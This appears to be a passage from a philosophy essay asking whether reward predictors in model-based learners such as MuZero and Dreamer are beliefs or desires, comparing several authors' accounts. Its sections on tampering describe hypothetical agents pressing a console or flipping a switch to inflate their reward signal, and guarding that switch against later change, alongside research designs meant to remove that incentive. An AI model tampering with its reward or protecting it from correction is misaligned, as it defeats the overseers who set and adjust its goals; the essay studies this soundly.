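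The third assumption is the easiest to doubt. A brightly coloured key may be much easier to learn than the chain of code that turns it into a number. A value-equivalent model also doesn't need to represent the camera until the camera affects reward. Cohen and colleagues could reply that an agent which meets the first assumption will consider the camera anyway, and that a mild bias against the idea won't stop it from running a test that takes little effort.

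MuZero and Dreamer do not satisfy the second assumption. Each trains a single reward predictor rather than assigning probabilities to several hypotheses, and neither plans experiments to find out what its reward depends on. (Plan2Explore explores to learn what it will see, not what will be rewarded.) The prediction about advanced agents therefore does not carry over to these programs, but the ambiguity remains, because no record of ordinary play can show whether a predictor is about the key or about the signal.

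### Judging the future by present standards

An agent that can tamper with its reward may have no reason to do so. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues explain why in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a small grid world in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. Each diamond in the goal area earns a reward of +1 and each rock −1, but the agent can reach a switch that makes rocks earn +1 too.

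Suppose there are one diamond and three rocks. An agent that plans for future reward signals expects 1 from delivering only the diamond and 1 + 3 = 4 from flipping the switch and delivering everything, so it flips the switch. A different agent predicts the same two futures but scores both with its current reward function. The future with the rocks is then worth 1 − 3 = −2, so this agent leaves the switch alone. Everitt and colleagues call the second approach current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function.

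This approach removes the incentive to change the reward function, but not every incentive to cheat. If the reward function takes a camera image as input, an agent could still show the camera a picture of diamonds. Someone else might also flip the switch later. An agent that considers how its future self would then behave has a reason to guard the switch, but one that plans as if it will always follow its present reward function does not.

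Everitt and colleagues write about safe design, not desire, but their distinction bears on the authority requirement. If an agent plans for future signals, its estimate of reward is a forecast, which is right if it matches the signal that arrives. An agent that keeps to its current reward function instead uses that function as the final standard for which futures are good.

### An agent that has never tampered

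MuZero and Dreamer combine features of both agents. They score imagined futures with their current reward predictor, but they train that predictor to forecast the reward signal.

Suppose the game with the key also has a console in a corner. Pressing it makes the program send a reward signal of 10 at every step from then on. The agent has often seen the console but has never pressed it. Two reward predictors fit its experience perfectly.

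| Imagined step | Output if the predictor follows the key | Output if it follows the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key | 1 | 1 |
| Walking past the console | 0 | 0 |
| Each step after pressing the console | 0 | 10 |

With γ = 0.9, an agent whose predictor follows the key values the five steps after pressing the console at 0, while an agent whose predictor follows the signal values them at about 41. The first agent fetches the key, and the second goes to the console. One can therefore test what a predictor is about by checking how it responds to imagined tampering, without letting the agent act.

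Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the predictor that follows the signal, because nothing in the agent's experience shows what the console does. But it may not produce one that neatly follows the key either. He et al. found that MuZero's predictions were least accurate for the actions it was least likely to take, and this agent has never pressed the console. The predictor might output 3 for pressing it, or −2. If it outputs 3, the agent may press the console because of a prediction error, without representing the reward signal.

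Once the agent starts pressing the console, it receives a real reward of 10 for each press. If the predicted reward for pressing the console started at 0 and each press closes a tenth of the gap between the prediction and 10, the prediction rises to 1 after one press, the same as for the key, and to 1.9 after two. The agent then has more reason to go to the console than to the key.

What the agent wants depends partly on whether the reward signal or the predictor constitutes its reward. If the signal does, the reward theory supports saying that the agent wanted the signal all along and has just discovered a better source of it, just as the theory implied that Marge wanted frog legs before she had tasted any. If the predictor does, the agent wanted the key, and pressing the console gave it a new desire, since before the first press the thought of pressing the console would have contributed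 nothing to learning.

A person who expected a drug to replace all their other interests might avoid it for that reason. MuZero and Dreamer cannot do the same, because their world models predict what will happen in the game, not how training will change the reward predictor. An agent whose current predictor assigns reward only to keys would have no reason to avoid the console except the few steps it would waste there.

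## Other accounts of what a reward predictor does

An agent that has learned to expect 1 point for a key goes and gets the key. Both the original reward theory and Pober's revision classify the predictor behind this behaviour by its role in learning. Other accounts start from action, from what mental states represent, or from the design of reinforcement learners. Some imply that the predictor is a desire or part of one, and others that it is only a belief about reward. Few of these accounts cover reward predictors directly, so most of these conclusions come from applying their premises to MuZero and Dreamer.

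### Does steering a search count as wanting?

On the action account, a desire is a disposition to act, and MuZero as a whole meets this criterion. It searches for actions that its model predicts will end with the key in hand, and if one route is blocked in the model, it takes another. PlaNet also meets the criterion, although it has nothing that would count as a desire under the reward theory.

The predictor's own contribution is harder to identify, because changing either its output or the dynamics function changes what the agent does. If the dynamics function wrongly places the key behind the blue door, the agent goes to the blue door, as a person with a false belief would. So a component can steer the search without being a desire. But an agent with this faulty dynamics function still looks for the key, only in the wrong place, whereas an agent whose predictor outputs 0 for the key pursues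 something else.

On the action account, the reward predictor is part of a desire in programs that search. In PlaNet, only the predictor scores plans, while in MuZero the value function also scores them. In Dreamer, the predictor helped produce the disposition to act but is not part of it, because the policy chooses actions without it.

### A belief and a rule

Given the same facts, MuZero could also be described as having a single desire, for reward, which its designers built into the search as a rule to prefer plans with the highest total reward. The predictor would then supply beliefs about which steps bring reward. A contributor to the online discussion *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* similarly describes model-based agents as having high reward as their goal and searching a world model for a trajectory that achieves it.

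The agent's choices fit both descriptions equally well, because the search adds up the same numbers under either one. If the predictor outputs 1 for a key and 5 for a chest, the agent can be described as wanting the chest five times as much as the key, or as wanting every point equally and expecting five times as many from the chest.

How the agent responds to a change in the game is better evidence. When the chest stops giving points, training lowers the prediction from 5 towards 0. If the predictor holds beliefs, the agent has learned that the chest no longer gives points, and it still wants points. If the predictor holds desires, the agent has stopped wanting the chest because the chest stopped giving points. People lose interest in a means when it stops working, but they don't usually lose an intrinsic desire this way. So while the predictor is in training, a belief and a rule seem the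 more natural description. A frozen predictor, like the one in Dreamer 4's third training phase, doesn't provide this evidence.

This reading is weakest where it treats the search rule as a desire. The search compares totals and favours the larger, but nothing in it represents reward as something to obtain. If following such a rule amounted to a desire, then someone who wants tea and company, and does whatever they want most, would also have a third desire, to do what they want most. A defender could reply that the rule is a desire in MuZero because the numbers it compares are estimates of something outside the program, whereas a person's desires are not estimates of anything. But this reply assumes an answer to a question the action account leaves open, whether a desire can be an estimate.

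The essayist Brian Tomasik distinguishes model-based learning from "belief-based" rewards, which classifies MuZero and Dreamer differently. In his account of model-based learning, an agent models the world to get better at obtaining simple rewards, such as eating a dot in Pac-Man. An agent with belief-based rewards computes the reward from what it believes. For example, it can feel relief when it comes to believe that it is safe from predators, even if its sensory input hasn't changed.

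MuZero is a model-based agent. Dreamer's policy learns from a reward that the program computes from its latent state, without input from the game, which is closer to a belief-based reward. But the function that computes this reward was trained to predict simple rewards, so Dreamer lies somewhere between the two.

### Acting for reasons

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that learners that search forward in a model of their environment are also capable of what "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

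MuZero and PlaNet search ahead before every move. Dreamer runs its model forward only in training, so it doesn't meet this criterion while it plays.

MuZero might go left because left leads to the key and the key brings a point. The predictor supplies the second part of this reason, but that does not settle whether the predictor is a belief or a desire, since a reason can cite either. A person can explain a trip to a café by saying that the coffee there is good (a belief) or that they want coffee (a desire).

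In his earlier paper, Butlin ascribes to reinforcement learners the goal of getting more reward over an episode. This favours interpreting a predicted reward as a belief, because the prediction gives the system information about how to achieve that goal. If the predictor wrongly outputs 2 for a move that brings 1, MuZero may make the move for that reason and do worse at its goal, as people do when they act on false beliefs.

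Butlin ascribes the goal to the whole system because of how it learned, so reward need not function as a goal within the search itself.

### Desire as a kind of content

Pearce (2016), in *A Pure Representationalist Account of Belief and Desire*, argues that beliefs and desires differ only in what they represent, whereas most philosophers distinguish them by what they do. On his view, a desire for tea is any state that represents tea as rewarding, whatever its causes or effects.

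Pearce thinks accounts of desire based on causal role have trouble explaining how people know what they want. Someone who wonders whether they want the soup usually thinks about the soup, not their own mind. According to Pearce, they learn what they want by attending to the content of reward representations, which neuroscientists posit to explain goal-directed learning. He concludes that the simplest explanation is that desires just are these representations.

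If an output of 1 represents picking up the key as rewarding, then on this account the predictor's output is a desire for the key, even though the output could be wrong and the reward signal will correct it. Pearce is mainly concerned with occurrent desires. MuZero would have a great many of these, because every positive prediction in its search would be a passing desire for a step the agent may never take. A person reading a menu may similarly be drawn to a dozen dishes for a moment each. Dreamer would have such desires only while it practises.

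A pure forecaster predicts another program's points, but its outputs affect nothing. If content alone makes a desire, the forecaster seems to have desires too, which is a problem for that view. Pearce could reply that the forecaster represents only that a number will arrive and doesn't represent anything as rewarding.

That reply has a problem if an engineer connects the forecaster's output to the player's learning without changing the network itself. If the network's outputs still represent only numbers, it has no more desire than it had on its own, although the player now learns to pursue whatever the network scores highly. If the new connection changes what the outputs represent, then the network's causal role does determine whether it has a desire, by affecting its content. Pearce can accept this, because he takes no position on what gives a state its content. But then we can't use his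 account to decide whether a predictor is a desire until we know what the program does with it.

### Desires that a demon edits

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes describes a model-based learner of this kind as two parties. One is an agent, DEDRA, who acts on her desires and starts with none. The other is a little demon that sees the reward signal and edits her desires to match it. If she has "10 points of desire" for something that turns out to bring a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desire. The demon doesn't understand the world or what her desires mean, so it relies on rules of thumb, such as changing the appeal of whatever she is thinking about.

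Byrnes calls a reward predictor a "reward model", and describes both it and the value function as DEDRA's own. Citing MuZero, he explains why she needs both. With no discounting, her value function might fall from 5 to 4 in one step of an imagined sequence. If the reward model predicts 1 for that step, the figures agree, because she expects to collect 1 during the step and 4 afterwards. If it predicts 0, they conflict, and she can revise one to fit the other without the demon's help. But only the demon can systematically shift her desires towards particular things in the world.

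For Byrnes, therefore, the reward predictor is part of what produces the agent's desires. It is only one part, because the demon tries to match how much she desires something to the total reward that follows. In MuZero, the closest equivalent to the strength of her desire is the total that the search computes for a plan, using both the reward predictor and the value function.

DEDRA's desires can also differ from what the demon responds to. The reward function is outside her, while her desires are defined on her world model and can only be for things she can represent. Byrnes argues that such an agent is usually trying to do something other than maximise its reward signal. One of his reasons is that later desires tend not to replace the first one that predicts a set of rewards well. A child learns that eating candy predicts certain rewards, and learns years later that certain signals in the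 brain predict them too. Because candy already predicts the rewards, there is no prediction error left to make the brain signals attractive. The same would hold for a program whose predictor has learned to respond to the key, at least until it tries the console and this produces a prediction error.

His description makes correcting a reward predictor look less like correcting a belief. He points out that his own hypothalamus and brainstem can edit and erase his deepest desires. He wouldn't mind if they made him prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if they gradually made him stop loving his children. Nobody would conclude from such a change that his love had been a forecast. If reward can edit human desires that are not beliefs, then a predictor is not shown to be a belief just because reward edits it.

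One objection is that Byrnes defines "desire" very broadly. He uses it for anything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when both are viable and under consideration, including a craving for another cigarette. The numbers in MuZero's search easily count as desires under that definition. He later narrows the idea to a function that takes a plan or thought and returns how desirable it is, but in MuZero the number this function returns is also an estimate of future reward.

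In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes learning as shaping motivation into an increasingly accurate approximation of the reward a plan will bring. If an approximation can be a desire, he doesn't need to deny that the predictor is an estimate.

### Reward signals as evidence

On the accounts so far, the reward signal is either what the agent is after or what shapes its desires. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, thinks that people have given two roles to whatever corresponds to reward in animals. They expect it to be simple enough to be an innate signal that updates the mind, and also to be what the animal is ultimately trying to achieve.

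He gives the two jobs to different things. The signal does the updating, while the target is basic value, the hidden quantity that the signal is evidence of. On this view, a reward predictor trained on the signal predicts evidence of basic value, much as someone might predict a thermometer's reading when the agent is interested in the temperature.

The two can differ even for an agent that reasons perfectly. Suppose the key's basic value is either 1 or 0, and the agent starts out thinking these equally likely. The key produces a signal of 1 with probability 0.9 if its basic value is 1, and with probability 0.2 if its basic value is 0. Otherwise the signal is 0. After one signal of 1, Bayes' rule gives

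P(value is 1 | signal) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 0.82

so the estimated basic value is 0.82. The predicted signal for the next key is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 0.77. If the true value is 1, more evidence takes the estimate of basic value to 1 and the predicted signal to 0.9. A perfect reward predictor would therefore stop at 0.9, and the agent would need something else to work out the value.

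The difference disappears if the signal is right on average. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary temporal-difference learning converges on the right values in simple settings if the average signal for each step equals that step's basic value. Learning fails if the signal is systematically wrong, as when the target is healthy eating and the signal is sugar. His example is someone who wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories, and then wants it less. A reward predictor could not keep such a correction, because training would push its output back to 1 if sugar kept producing a signal of 1.

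MuZero and Dreamer have no separate estimate of basic value. In an online comment signed paul dfr, de Font-Reaulx treats standard reinforcement learning as the special case in which the reward signal is perfectly accurate and the agent knows it. In that case, a forecast of the signal is also an estimate of basic value. In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, he says that estimates of value differ from other estimates because they govern behaviour. If so, the reward predictor would be both an estimate and part of what motivates the agent.

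He adds in the comment that an agent unsure of its signal would have reason to avoid irreversible actions, since it might later find that what it pursued was not valuable. MuZero and Dreamer have no such reason, because they have no measure of how far to trust the signal.

It is not obvious what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx denies that it has to exist outside the mind. He imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness and whose psychology we could explain even if nothing were holy. On this account, basic value is whatever scalar regulates motivation in proportion to its size. In Dreamer, the scalar that comes closest to regulating motivation this way is the return it computes from predicted rewards and the critic's values, and that return is not hidden. To call it an estimate of something further, we have to find that thing in how the program works, and the only candidate seems to be the reward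 signal.

A program could be built to treat reward as evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes agents that learn a utility function by using the reward signal as information about their goal. De Font-Reaulx holds that a rational agent of the kind he describes would not tamper with its signal, because doing so would create misleading evidence. Everitt and Hutter also constrain the agent's actions to remove the incentive to tamper, which suggests that treating reward as evidence may not be enough to prevent tampering in every design.

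### Where the aim comes from

As de Font-Reaulx summarises it, a 2025 paper by the philosopher Chandra Sripada holds that minds have simple, non-conceptual representations of expected value, which steer behaviour. De Font-Reaulx also accepts such representations, but disagrees with Sripada about what they estimate. In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada describes value representations as predictions of future cumulative reward. The reward function, which a designer or biology has to specify in advance, captures the agent's aims. It can't be learned this way, because it sets the standard by which the learning succeeds or fails.

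According to Sripada, an agent that gets reward for cheese and none for grapes can choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but not knowingly and competently. On this view, an agent that goes left because its predictor outputs 2, when going left actually brings a reward of 1, is ignorant of the reward rather than pursuing a different aim. The reward predictor is therefore a belief about what the reward function will deliver.

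Dreamer complicates the verdict because its reward predictor is learned and also sets the standard by which its policy learns. Sripada argues that if an agent learns its reward function, some higher-order reward function must select among the candidates. In Dreamer, the higher-order standard is how accurately the predictor matches the reward signal, and the agent does not seek that accuracy as a reward. His argument explains where the learned reward function came from, but leaves open whether the policy is aimed at the predicted reward or the game's reward.

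He also allows that a person can become attached to new sources of reward. In his example, someone becomes attached to a football team, the Detroit Lions, through things that are innately appealing: time with Dad and friends, and displays of athleticism. The team then produces reward signals of its own. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner kept learning from its predictor after the caregiver left, so it seems closer to this fan than to an agent with a false belief.

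Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, derive reward from goals. An animal aims to be in certain states, called setpoints, and a reward is a reduction in its distance from them, as in the model of rats' appetite for salt. If an animal is 4 units short of water and 3 short of food, its distance from the goal is √(4² + 3²) = 5. A unit of water reduces this to √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24, for a reward of 0.76, while a unit of food reduces it to √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.47, for a reward of 0.53, so the animal should drink first. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also acquire setpoints for things like financial stability and moral worth.

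A reward predictor in such an animal would forecast how far a step will move the animal towards the setpoint. This forecast is a belief about progress, and the setpoint is the better candidate for the desire. MuZero and Dreamer do not represent setpoints. Juechems and Summerfield write that in standard reinforcement learning, goals only emerge as a by-product of policies that optimise expected reward.

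De Font-Reaulx objects that their account leads to a regress. If people learn new goals, something has to determine which goals are worth learning, and goals were supposed to do that. Sripada can stop the regress at what is innately appealing, and de Font-Reaulx stops it at basic value, which never changes. De Font-Reaulx also objects that accounts that make innate signals the target reduce science and love to mere means of setting off those signals. Sripada's attachments are one way to avoid this result.

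Sripada, and Juechems and Summerfield, separate the part of an agent that describes the world from the part that evaluates it. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) raises the possibility that the two emerge together from an agent's goal. MuZero partly fits this suggestion, since one network outputs both the next latent state and the predicted reward, and rewards help shape the latent states. If the two cannot be separated, the question of whether that network holds beliefs or desires may have no answer. But Sekar and colleagues were able to replace Plan2Explore's reward predictor and keep its world model, so the two can be separated in at least some programs.

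### The premise that divides them

| Account | What the reward predictor is | What the agent is after |
|---|---|---|
| Action account | Part of a desire in MuZero and PlaNet, but not in Dreamer | Whatever it is disposed to bring about |
| Belief and a rule | A belief | Reward |
| Butlin | Closest to a belief | Greater reward over an episode |
| Pearce | A desire, if it represents things as rewarding | Whatever it represents as rewarding |
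| Byrnes | Part of the agent's desires | Things in its world model |
| De Font-Reaulx | A forecast of evidence, and an estimate of basic value if the signal is accurate | Basic value |
| Sripada | A belief | What the reward function rewards |
| Juechems and Summerfield | A belief about progress | Its setpoints, if it has any |

Pearce's account is the only one on which the predictor could be a complete desire by itself. The other accounts require a search, a learning process or a goal in addition to the predictor before anything counts as wanting. They also all allow the predictor to be an estimate that the reward signal corrects.

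These accounts disagree about whether a desire can be a correctable estimate. On Sripada's account, and on the reading of MuZero as a belief and a rule, the agent's aim lies in the standard that corrects its estimates. A predictor that has to match that standard is then a belief about how to achieve the aim. Byrnes and Pearce allow that a state can be a desire even if reward can correct it, and the action account doesn't address the question. De Font-Reaulx agrees with Sripada that the standard lies outside the estimate, but he also thinks that being motivated means pursuing what one estimates to be valuable.

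When DEDRA has 10 points of desire and receives a reward of −5, Byrnes and Sripada would therefore describe the same change in the program's weights differently. Byrnes would say that it changes what she wants, and Sripada would say that she learns what her actions bring about.
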